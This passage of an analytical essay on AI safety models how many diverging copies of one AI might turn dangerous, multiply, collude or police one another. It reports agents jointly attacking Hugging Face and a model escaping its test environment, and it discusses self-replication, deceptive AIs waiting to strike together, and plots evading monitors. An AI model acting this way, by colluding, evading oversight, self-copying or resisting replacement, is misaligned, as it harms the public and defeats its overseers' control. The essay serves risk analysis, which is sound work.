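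The agents on OpenAI's message board came closest to being many diverging copies of one AI. Most were instances of one model, and many ran for days, with transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They took on quite different roles. The agent that started the main board was stuck on an impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first one handed over its notes. The new agent became a leading organiser and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents became recruiters, or volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Agents also got in each other's way, and some complained when another agent overwrote their work.

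After a few days in different circumstances, agents that had started out identical had different plans and roles and were in some conflict, but they differed little over whether to join the attack. This could mean that aims diverge more slowly than roles and local knowledge. However, the agents were reading the same messages, so their memories were never really separate, and the board may have kept their aims similar. Agents that had worked apart for the same few days might have disagreed more.

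The board also gave the agents something like a memory that outlasted them. When a run ended, the agent's context was lost, but its notes, tools and conventions stayed. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method for signing messages that the first wave had developed. In the British tests, too, later agents picked up what an earlier one had left behind. In both cases, fresh copies did not start clean, because habits passed between runs through material stored outside the model, with no change to its weights.

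The measurements suggest that copies given the same task tend to fail together. But none of these agents learned on the job as a brain-like AGI would, so we can't tell from the measurements how long the similarity would last once the copies began to learn separately.

There is even less evidence from ordinary use. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, lists correlated failure among agents with the same base model as a known concern. But most of the numbers come from benchmarks and from tests that gave agents unusual freedom or impossible tasks. AISI has no clear indication that behaviour like that in its ten bad runs has occurred outside testing.

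## Could one dangerous copy be enough for a catastrophe?

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which fell far short of a catastrophe. This doesn't show that k, the number of dangerous copies needed for a catastrophe, is above 700, because those agents were trying to learn how a scoring program worked, not to cause mass harm. A copy that was trying to cause mass harm might find a weapon that one actor can use alone, or it might make its own helpers.

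### Technologies that give one actor enormous power

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks that only luck has kept us from drawing one. His main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city.

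Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

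One easy bomb destroys one city, so easy bombs are not an example of k = 1, though people often take them as one. Bostrom expects them to cause devastation because, among billions of people, hundreds would each choose to destroy at least one city. One person in ten million, for example, would be 800 people in a world of 8 billion. He contrasts two technologies that each take a five-person team a year of work. If the product is a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that kills billions after one release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years, and only in this case is k equal to one team.

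A threshold in the hundreds would protect a small fleet but not a large one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 300 dangerous copies. The example fleet has practically no chance of having that many if its copies are independent. A fleet of 300 million, with the same probability p of each copy being dangerous, would have about 30,000.

Copies also differ from people in ways that matter to Bostrom's argument. An owner can log everything a copy does on the owner's machines, and so can watch it far more closely than any state watches its citizens. Copies of a well-tested original might also include no apocalyptic residual at launch. Bostrom lists removing the wide spread of motives as one of four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, though he thinks it holds little promise for people. But a year of separate learning could create such a spread among the copies.

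### One copy that becomes many

A dangerous copy could start more copies of itself, which no human criminal can do. Each new copy would begin with everything the dangerous one had learned, including its values. The correlation between copies in the original fleet would then matter much less, because the dangerous copy's helpers would be copies of itself rather than of the safe original. If the number of copies doubled every day, one would become more than 1,000 in ten days and more than 10,000 in two weeks.

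Each new copy needs hardware to run on. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that a human-level AGI working at human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He also expects the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems. If he is right, a dangerous copy could hide on ordinary computers. If it needed a thousand times as much hardware, it would have to break into data centres, and its owner and the police would have far fewer places to search. Byrnes bases the guess on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he says most people in AI safety expect a very different path to AGI.

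The outcome depends on whether the copies spread faster than people find them. Let R be the average number of new copies that each dangerous copy starts before someone finds and deletes it. If R is 0.5, one dangerous copy leads to an average of two in total, counting the original. If R is 0.9, it leads to ten. Above 1, the number can grow without limit, although an outbreak may still die out by luck while it is small. In the simplest model, which uses a Poisson distribution for the number of new copies, an outbreak that starts from one copy dies out 42% of the time at R = 1.5 and 20% of the time at R = 2. Even if a catastrophe takes 1,000 copies, a single dangerous copy would have about an 80% chance of reaching that number at R = 2, unless something else stopped the spread.

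Finding every copy gets much harder as the copies multiply. Suppose 1,000 are running and a search finds each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 1,000 is about 0.004%, and ten would survive on average. If those ten kept doubling daily, they would number 1,000 again within a week. The AI researcher David Krueger argues that people can't stop a loose rogue AI from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain all the copies. After an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, he wanted the company to show with very high confidence that the model's weights had not left its servers. He thought it was not enough for outsiders to consider this unlikely.

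Self-copying has a drawback for the dangerous copy too. Its own copies would keep learning in different places, so their values could drift from its own, just as its values drifted from the original's. It might therefore be cautious about spreading widely, or it might switch off learning in its copies and accept less capable helpers.

### A well-meaning copy that misjudges

A copy doesn't need bad values to cause a disaster. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several agents can act for the whole group. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. All of them want what is best for everyone, but the most optimistic one decides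 for the group. In a real case from 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a few imported rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, N agents each consider an action whose true value to everyone is V*. Each agent wants to act only if V* is positive, but it sees V* plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If V* is negative, an agent wrongly judges the action to be good with probability:

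p = 1 − F(−V*)

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent acts follows from the at-least-one formula, with a misjudgment in place of bad values:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is moderately harmful, with V* = −1. A single agent makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%, with ten it is 82%, and with twenty 97%.

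Ten thousand copies could make mistakes that a single agent almost never would. If V* is −4, a copy misjudges the action about once in 32,000 times, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies does so is 27%. That is the risk from one decision that every copy faces once, and copies that work for years would face many such decisions.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. In one, an agent requires a higher estimate before it acts, because if it is the only one in favour, it has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of their model, the best cut-off is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The agents don't need to communicate for this to work, but each has to know roughly how many others could act.

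They can also vote. With five agents and V* = −1, the chance of the harmful action falls from 58% when any one can act alone to 3% when a majority must agree. For copies, such a vote would raise k from one to three. Requiring everyone to agree would block too many useful actions, since one with V* = 1 would fail 58% of the time because at least one agent wrongly judged it harmful. An owner could require several copies to approve any irreversible step. But a dangerous copy would have no reason to obey this rule, so the owner would have to enforce it through access controls that no single copy could bypass.

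Identical copies suffer less from the curse because they tend to make the same errors. If all 10,000 made the same estimate, the chance of a mistake at V* = −1 would be 16%, the same as for one agent, and voting would not reduce it. Divergence makes voting more useful, but it also creates more independent chances for some copy to act wrongly when no vote is required.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the worry, and Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. Much of what people now recognise as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks more easily than failed ones. They also suggest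 that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra unilateralism helped. The historical record is also weak evidence about k, because no one would be left to record a mistake that ended civilisation.

### One copy among thousands of equals

If a dangerous copy can't easily multiply or use a weapon that needs no helpers, there is a good case that k is large. In the example fleet, each copy has a ten-thousandth of the computing power, the access its job requires, and whatever money it can steal before someone notices. The debt-collecting copy could ruin some debtors but would have trouble doing much more. Byrnes describes humanity as 8 billion copies of basically one brain design. He uses the comparison to show how much one general design can learn, but it also supports a large k, because no one has ever taken over the world alone.

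In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio estimates that a cluster of 10,000 processors of the kind used to train large language models draws about a million watts, while a human brain uses about 12. He says a single rogue AI could do a lot of damage with that much power. This is a good reason to worry about one AI that controls a whole cluster, but a much weaker reason to worry about one of 10,000 copies sharing it.

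*AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they outnumbered people, had more resources and coordinated. This implies that at this level of ability, a large number of copies would have to act together. A comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, says that a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, both human and AI, to gain control of the world, and that the gains from specialisation make this extremely unlikely. Another commenter replied that AIs might surpass the most capable human specialists even without specialising. If the AIs are copies of one system, this reply applies only to the human competitors, because the other copies would have improved too.

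*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* claims that powerful agents with conflicting goals nearly always end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring one another. The claim is most plausible when the agents are about equally strong, as copies of one system would be at first. Bostrom's parable of sparrows that try to raise an owl as their servant describes the opposite case, in which one side becomes far stronger. Even among equals, "nearly always" may not be enough, because if 99.99% of 10,000 copies settled into a peaceful arrangement, one copy would still be outside it.

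These arguments are mostly about control, which is much harder to achieve than destruction. A copy would have to defeat or win over nearly everyone else to run the world, but it might need only a laboratory and a few unwitting helpers to release a germ. The usual reply is that an AI with long-term goals wouldn't kill everyone, because it would need people to run the power grid and make its chips. Byrnes doubts this protects us, because he expects that some AGIs could survive without people after very little preparation, almost as soon as AGI exists. A copy might also have goals that don't depend on its own survival, or act on a mistaken belief that it was helping.

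### Can people contain a single rogue superintelligence?

Public warnings about AI often involve systems far beyond human ability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers were warning that rogue versions of superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In 2026, Krueger argued for k = 1 using an exercise he had joined in Washington about a year earlier, based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. When the AI in the game openly turned against people, the players shut it down around the world and unplugged the servers, but securing everything took a few months. By then, a much smarter AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone.

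The game reflects what informed people expected, which is only weak evidence of what would actually happen. But it illustrates how k can depend on the speed of detection. The players removed nearly all of the AI and still lost, because the remaining copies were capable enough to recover.

Krueger considers it "basically guaranteed", unless people change course, that somebody's individual instance of a superintelligent AI will go rogue, because a user tells it to, because it misreads a command, or because it just "snaps". The at-least-one formula gives this some support, since a tiny p can still produce rogue instances when N is in the millions. Krueger says that people who worry about rogue AI now tend to imagine all the copies of a model scheming for a long time and then turning at once, which he thinks could also happen. He criticises researchers who are content if AIs misbehave only 1%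 of the time, and says he has never seen a satisfying argument that a few rogue AIs would be harmless.

He thinks whether one instance would be fatal depends on what opposes it. Against people alone, it could wait, set them against one another, or build up technology at a secret base. He is less sure it would win against other AIs. They might have to be as capable as the rogue AI and free to act at superhuman speed, so AIs that only carried out simple, predictable orders could lose. People might therefore have to give up a lot of control to their own AIs to stop it. This also assumes that those AIs, which might include other copies of the rogue, would side with people.

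The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is more hopeful. If people solve alignment, AIs that share their goals can compete for control as effectively as a rogue one, so the outcome depends mostly on how many AIs each side has. One dangerous copy among 10,000 equals would start with 0.01% of the fleet's resources and would probably lose. Krueger objects that this relies on a perfectly aligned AI that never has to worry about its own creations going rogue. The assumption also applies only to contests over resources. If one copy releases a deadly germ, the other 9,999 gain nothing from being able to release one too.

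### Why k may fall as AI improves

The ability gap has two parts: the gap between a dangerous copy and other copies, and the gap between that copy and people. Copies start with the same abilities, so the first gap is zero at launch and may stay small. The gap with people could grow with every improvement to the system. If people are the main defence, k may fall steadily even if no copy ever becomes more capable than the others.

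Byrnes expects this gap to open very quickly. He thinks that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, it may take only zero to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, compared with the millions that *AI 2027* assumes. He expects the first such system to have an opportunity to take over the world by itself before any company deploys it. In that case k is 1 and the fleet of 10,000 copies never exists. Arguments about the diversity of a fleet apply only if progress is slow enough for a company to sell the system first.

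The balance of attack and defence differs between kinds of harm. If an attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the single domain theorem. It is close to true by definition, so the dispute is about whether such a domain exists. The paper speculatively rates biology, where an AI might design new pathogens, as strongly favouring attack. If there were five domains sufficient for takeover, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of holding each one, they would hold all five only 77% of the time. More layers of defence in one domain would make it harder to break but would not protect the other four.

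Defenders also have to obey the law. A private security firm's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' servers, and a police AI can act only in its own territory and after someone breaks a law. A rogue copy could spread to any server it could hack and pay people with stolen money. But defenders may have public trust, help from the authorities, and lawful access to money and staff, which the rogue copy would lack. The essay concludes that it is uncertain which side would have the advantage, and that a world with many AIs could face an existential threat even if researchers solved alignment.

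Faster detection raises k by leaving a dangerous copy less time to gather resources or copy itself. Frequent replacement may also push a copy to act early. The same essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that a model due for replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning. A weak attempt would probably fail and warn everyone. A copy that expected to keep running for years could wait until k had fallen.

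Since no one knows k, a developer has to allow for several values. Suppose she is 90% sure that a catastrophe takes 1,000 dangerous copies but sees a 10% chance that one is enough. If the copies in the example fleet are independent, the risk of catastrophe is about 6.3% a year, and almost all of it comes from the case she thinks unlikely, that one copy is enough. In the beta-binomial fleet with a correlation of 0.01, the risk is about 0.45% a year.

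The number of dangerous copies can also grow while k, the number needed for a catastrophe, falls. If the same fleet ran for five years with no replacements and no dangerous copy showed itself, it would contain about five dangerous copies on average. If an update to the whole fleet then lowered k from 1,000 to five, there would be about a 56% chance that enough dangerous copies were already running, even though the update hadn't changed any copy's values.

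## Would the other copies stop a dangerous one or join it?

If one copy in a fleet of 10,000 turns dangerous, the other 9,999 are probably the best defenders available, because they are about as capable as it is and work at the same speed, which may not be true of people. For the same reasons, they would be its most useful accomplices if they joined it.

### AIs that police one another

The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* describes an optimistic scenario in which someone has built a superhuman AI and can get each instance to look after a particular person's interests. Running many instances for different people might then be safer than running one, because the others could shut down any that got out of control.

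In the model, each of n AIs has a capability drawn independently at random from the same distribution. An AI with capability x tries to get out of control with probability p(x). The other AIs shut it down if their joint strength, C, is greater than x. Otherwise, a catastrophe happens. The model has four versions, which differ in how C depends on the other AIs' capabilities.

Suppose the AIs can't combine their efforts, so C is the capability of the strongest of the others. Only the most capable AI can then escape, and the chance of catastrophe is the chance that it tries. If p is the same at every capability, adding AIs doesn't change that chance. If more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong, adding AIs raises it, because the highest of many random draws tends to be higher than the highest of a few. For example, if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and p(x) is x/10, the chance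 of catastrophe is 5% with one AI and about 9% with ten. The author thinks p is more likely to rise with capability than to fall, since more advanced AIs would probably have more complicated motivations, but admits that this is a guess.

If the AIs cooperate perfectly, C is the sum of their capabilities, and an errant AI has to be stronger than all the others together. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the strongest of n AIs is that strong is 1/(n − 1)!, which falls from one half for three AIs to one in 24 for five and about one in 363,000 for ten.

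Real cooperation would fall between these extremes, so the third version adds a collaboration cost, c. When M helpers work together, their strength is the sum of their capabilities divided by M^c, and the AIs choose whichever team is strongest. At c = 0 cooperation is perfect, and at c = 1 or more a team is never stronger than its best member. The fourth version also multiplies C by an asymmetry, a. If a is below 1, escaping is easier than catching. The author expects a to be below 1 because an errant AI can probably hide its intentions until the best moment to act.

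Suppose the errant AI has a capability of 10 and four helpers trying to stop it have 6, 5, 4 and 3. With c = 0.5 and no asymmetry (a = 1), the strongest helper alone has a strength of 6, the best two have 7.8, the best three have 8.7, and all four have 9, so the errant AI escapes. If c were 0.4, the four would have a strength of 10.3 and catch it. At c = 0.5, adding five more helpers of capability 3 would raise the group's strength to 11, also enough to catch it. But if a were 0.37, the author's middle guess, those nine helpers would have a strength of about 4.

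Nobody knows the right values, so the author tries many. The author assumes that the chance of an AI going wrong averages 5%, that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a is probably below 1. Early on, before the AIs' capabilities have spread far apart, the chance of catastrophe in 95% of the combinations is at most 15% with ten AIs and at most about 1% with 200.

The protection fades because, in the author's view, improvements arrive at random times and each one multiplies an AI's capability instead of adding a fixed amount. A lucky AI therefore gets further and further ahead. With the early settings, the best of 200 AIs is typically about 15 times as capable as the median one. With the later settings, it is about 5,000 times as capable, and cooperation among the rest matters much less. The chance of catastrophe is then quite likely to exceed 10%, even with 200 AIs.

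Copies of one system would start in the best phase of this model, because they are equally capable at launch. If a is 0.37, ten copies can stop one of them if c is below about 0.54, and 10,000 copies can do it if c is below about 0.89. A large fleet can therefore cooperate quite badly and still stop a dangerous copy. But the author points out that the model leaves out errant AIs that hide their plans and then help one another.

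### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Cooperation among AIs against the people they work for is called collusion, and people were arguing about it long before any AI could collude. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought that people could get trustworthy answers from several untrustworthy AIs by making them check one another. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea, which he set out at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019).

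Drexler was arguing against a common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and so act as one. He thought collusion is easier when there are few AIs, when they are alike and can talk freely, when they face the same decisions repeatedly and can see what the others did, and when a plot can succeed without everyone. It is harder under the opposite conditions, and when the AIs have opposed aims and know little about the wider situation. Drexler added that developers would often want the conditions that make collusion harder anyway, since competing designs and independent critics produce better work.

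Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, rejected the idea of relying on AIs to stop each other in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals alongside humanity. He thought they would naturally cooperate with each other and leave people out, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in its agreements.

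In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs tiny machines for people. People ask a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the designs. The first AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a deadly design, even though the two AIs want different things and may never have spoken. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, where people can't see it. The checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe fairly between the designer and the checker.

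Later that year Drexler replied that his claim was narrower than his critics supposed. He argued that because they had said AIs would always collude, he only needed to show that some arrangements would prevent it, and one arrangement that failed didn't refute him. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he doubted that they could do anything strong enough to stop a more powerful AI from destroying the world six months later.

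Others argued about whether AIs with unrelated goals would have any reason to ally. One of Yudkowsky's critics reasoned that if each AI wants to control the whole future, they are rivals, and an AI might as well ally with people against another AI. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that two rival AIs could still both prefer an even chance of controlling the universe to being switched off. If each cares only about winning, a plot that is sure to succeed gives it a 50% chance of control, while exposing the other AI leaves people in charge of both.

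By the same reasoning, a plot would be less attractive to copies that had diverged than to copies that shared a goal. Copies with the same goal needn't divide the gains, because a win for any of them achieves what they all want. If 10,000 copies all wanted different things and would divide the gains equally, each could expect only a ten-thousandth. People could more easily offer a copy more than that, provided it trusted them to keep the bargain, though a ten-thousandth of everything may still be more than people would ever offer.

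*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* later defended Yudkowsky's conclusion without relying on superhuman feats of reasoning. Rival colonial powers often hated each other and still cooperated to exploit the peoples they conquered. The post argues that they needed no loyalty to do this, because they could negotiate with each other more quickly than with those peoples. In its example, a tribe offers to help one colonial power trap the other. But the two powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, so the targeted power learns of the scheme and makes a better offer.

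This is a plausible account of how the weak get cut out of deals, and it would fit copies well, since they could get through a year's worth of human negotiation in an afternoon. But in all the examples, the powerful did collude. *Cooperation with and Between AGIs* (2022) looks at unequal groups more broadly and gives cats as a mixed example. Cats have got people to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care, which is remarkable success for the weaker party. But people have also cooperated to spay cats, and they talk to one another in ways that pressure reluctant owners to go along.

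Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) repeats the argument and suggests organising AI the way people organise large institutions, with competing systems that propose and criticise plans and people who choose among them. In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, researchers claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and recommend a varied ecosystem of competing AIs that correct one another. They also say they have shown that agents can influence other agents without central control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced others in this way, and most of those they influenced joined the attack.

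Even if Drexler is right, a fleet of diverging copies doesn't fit what he has in mind well. He wants fixed models that treat each problem as a single decision, with no memory of earlier ones. Copies that learn for years would remember how the others had behaved, which would make it much easier to build trust. They would also start with the same aims. When a critic raised the danger of copies colluding, Drexler agreed that a system must sometimes treat several copies as one source of information, and said that many roles call for AIs that aren't copies. A year of different work would make the copies less alike, but it wouldn't give them opposed aims unless their jobs happened to.

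### How long a plot stays secret

To illustrate Drexler's point about numbers, suppose each copy that learns of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The plot stays secret 82% of the time with 20 members, 5% of the time with 300, and about 0.004% of the time with 1,000. This is the at-least-one formula again, but here it helps people, because one honest copy is enough to expose the plot. A high threshold k therefore protects people in two ways, since a catastrophe would need more dangerous copies and they would find it harder to keep the secret.

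This result also depends on independence. Suppose instead that the copies are so alike that either all of them would report the plot or none would, with a 99% chance that none would. The plot then stays secret 99% of the time, however many members it has. Adding members makes exposure more likely only if the copies differ in their willingness to report the plot, which is a reason to want divergence apart from any effect it has on how many copies turn dangerous.

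Plotters also choose whom to approach. Dictators often keep their inner circle small because a large one gives a rebel more people to recruit. One of Drexler's critics used this to argue that more actors can make collusion easier. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even for people. Both can be true, depending on how many copies a plot needs. If it needs every copy, adding copies makes it more likely to fail. If it needs 300, a fleet of 10,000 gives the plotters more candidates than a fleet of 1,000, and they can start with those most likely to agree. They would still have to judge each candidate correctly before revealing anything.

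An honest copy also has to do more than refuse. The Hugging Face attack went on without the agent that had called it malicious.

### Early warning

Diversity may also cause copies to act at different times, so people could learn from the first failure before the rest follow. In the example fleet, if the copies are independent, about one turns dangerous each year. If the owner needs a month to respond to the first, a second has an 8% chance of turning in the meantime. With 100,000 copies that chance is 57%, so the owner of a larger fleet needs to respond faster.

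Differences in timing can help even if every copy has the same flaw. Suppose the copies in the earlier example, which all reach the same conclusion by reflection after two years on average, reach a dangerous one. The first of the 10,000 would reach it in about two hours. If only one in 100 of those that reached it then did something noticeable, the owner would see the first sign after about a week. A thousand copies would have reached it after about 11 weeks, so if k is 1,000 the owner would have about ten weeks to find the cause and stop it.

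Early warning is most useful when copies share a weakness but act on it at different times, because the first failure reveals a weakness that the others have too. If the copies are fully independent, the owner has much more time to respond, but one copy's failure gives no information about the rest, and there may be no common cause to fix.

All this assumes that a dangerous copy acts soon after it turns. In 2020, Evan Hubinger argued that AIs will probably be similarly aligned, and he gave a reason to expect that dangerous ones would wait, leaving people without an early warning. He was concerned with deceptive AIs, which behave well until they can get away with behaving badly. A deceptive AI whose goals no other AI shares may have to act before it is ready, because its developers might replace it with an AI that has different values, or another deceptive AI might move first. People could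 then catch it and learn from the attempt. But if the deceptive AIs all want much the same thing, it matters little to each of them whether another replaces it or moves first. They can wait until they are strong enough and then all act at once, in a way that people can't undo.

One of Hubinger's critics agreed that similarity would remove one source of warnings, an AI exposing another. But warnings could come in several other ways:

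- An AI too incompetent to have clear goals could do something bad that shows how more capable versions would behave.
- A misaligned AI could try a deceptive plan and bungle it.
- A competent one that was about to be replaced could try a plan that it knew would probably fail.
- People could demonstrate the problem convincingly before it did any harm.

Hubinger replied that the second and third would be less likely among similar AIs, since a joint attempt is harder to bungle and a replacement would probably have similar goals. He didn't count a demonstration as a warning, because nobody is harmed.

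The critic also pointed out that people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and asked why AIs would be different. A third participant compared deceptive AIs to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain. The crew turns gradually, but the captain gets no warning. If AIs learn to judge whether a takeover would succeed before they are able to carry one out, their first attempt will probably succeed.

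The two sides were partly talking about different things. The critic gave rough odds on the warnings people would get, assuming that AI abilities grew without sudden jumps and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs could do the damage in question. He gave 95% for some minor real harm, 90% for something the law would punish, such as an AI embezzling from its company, and 60% for a major case, such as an AI blowing up a building and hiding its plan from its designers. Although he was arguing that there would be warnings, he gave only 20% for a failed attempt at world takeover.

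The attack on Hugging Face fits the critic's forecast better than Hubinger's. Nearly identical agents broke into a real company without waiting until they were strong enough to win anything large. Hundreds of them took part together, so the attack was both a warning and a simultaneous defection. It is weak evidence about takeovers, because agents with such a narrow aim had no reason to wait.

Divergence weakens the reason Hubinger gave for copies to be patient. A copy whose values have drifted can't rely on the others to share its aims, and those aims disappear if its owner replaces it with a fresh copy of the original. It therefore has more reason to act early and alone, which makes a failed attempt more likely and gives people more warning. Divergence also makes a dangerous copy more reckless, which raises the risk if k is 1. Even identical copies might have some reason to hurry, since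 each could care about its own survival or bank balance. Hubinger expected copies with such preferences to be able to bargain over them fairly easily.

### Whether the sound copies trust one another

People who argue that diversity limits the risk usually consider only how divergence reduces trust among plotting copies. Sound copies also need trust to cooperate, and whatever makes cooperation harder for one group probably makes it harder for the other. In the redundancy model, that would mean a higher collaboration cost c.

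To see what this does, take 10,000 equally capable copies and let the dangerous ones pool their strength by the same rule as the others. Keep the asymmetry a at 0.37, in favour of the dangerous side. The number of dangerous copies that could defeat all the rest is then:

| Collaboration cost, c | Dangerous copies needed to win |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,690 |
| 0.5 | about 1,190 |
| 0.8 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 1 |

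When copies can cooperate easily, the number of sound copies decides the outcome. As cooperation gets harder, numbers matter less, but the dangerous copies keep the advantage of surprise. Mutual distrust therefore favours the smaller side, even though it hampers both. In this model, divergence that raised c from 0.5 to 0.8 would help the dangerous copies more than recruiting 1,000 other copies would. The rule was built for a few AIs of different strengths and may not hold for thousands of equals, but the effect should go in the same direction as long as the dangerous side has some advantage in acting first.

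The sound copies might find it easier to cooperate than the plotters would. The critic who expected AIs with unrelated goals to be rivals also thought that AIs aligned with humanity, even imperfectly, would share a goal, while the others would share only a temporary interest. He compared the two groups to the democracies and the Axis powers in the Second World War. Another commenter objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting that won the war in Europe. The example shows at most that a common enemy can unite allies who agree on little else, and plotters can have a common enemy too.

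The sound copies also have to identify the dangerous one. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is dangerous, and the others recognise a dangerous copy 90% of the time and mistake a sound one for dangerous 1% of the time. In a group of 10,000, they would accuse about 100 sound copies, and the chance that any accused copy is dangerous would be under 1%. Divergence probably makes these mistakes more common. The hospital copy, for example, may see the debt-collecting copy's ordinary phone calls as evidence of bad values. A dangerous copy can also make false accusations, which stand out less the more often sound copies accuse one another by mistake.

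Sound copies wouldn't need to agree about everything to stop a dangerous one, just as people with different politics can agree to call the police about a murder. The hospital copy and the debt-collecting copy might disagree about how hard to press a frightened debtor and still immediately unite against a copy trying to release a pathogen. But that copy would first spend months on smaller offences, such as lying to suppliers and hiding payments, and the others might never agree that these were serious enough to act on.

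## Is it safer to give copies different values on purpose?

So far the copies have come to disagree by accident, because they did different work. An owner could instead train separate groups of copies to hold different values before any of them starts a job. This planned diversity is meant to provide the benefit claimed in the diversity argument, that the copies are unlikely to all fail at once, without leaving their values to whatever a job such as debt collection happens to reward.

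Developers of language models already have a tool that could give copies different values. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each publish a document, often called a constitution, describing the values they want their models to have. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that such documents matter less as instructions to a model than as a guide for creating and grading its training data. The nearest equivalent in a brain-like AGI would be a different reward function for each group of copies. That would be harder to do, since nobody yet knows how to write even one reward function that produces kindness.

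### Chosen values and drifted values

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a baseline language model with one trained on a constitution that drew on public input. The two did equally well on language and maths tests, but the publicly guided model showed less bias on nine social dimensions. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. So developers can change a model's values in a chosen direction without making it less capable, at least when the differences are this mild.

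A designer can also reject constitutions that test badly. Suppose she drafts 20, trains a test group of copies on each, and drops the five whose copies deceive customers most often. Unless her tests are useless, the remaining 15 will be better on average than the original 20. Drift has no such step, and the copies' work may reward worse behavior. If the debt collectors' managers keep praising whichever copy presses hardest, the average copy in that office gets worse. Planned diversity could therefore spread failures out while leaving p, the chance that any given copy becomes dangerous, roughly unchanged. Drift may also spread failures out, but it may raise p as well.

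Training a model on a constitution doesn't guarantee that it will have the values the constitution describes. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers divided Claude's constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models, which Anthropic had trained on it, broke them much less often than older ones. Claude still occasionally used fabricated data. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank, concedes that Claude won't follow the constitution 100% of the time.

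Planned diversity also wouldn't stop drift. Designers can choose the values copies start with, but can only influence how those values change. Copies that started from ten different constitutions would keep learning, and if all of them spent two years collecting debts, the job might make their values more alike.

### A hundred constitutions instead of one

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that every leading AI company build many AIs on many constitutions, and it gives four reasons. Diversification would lower risk, make AI more politically legitimate, create value that emerges from the variety itself, and keep one set of values from becoming locked in.

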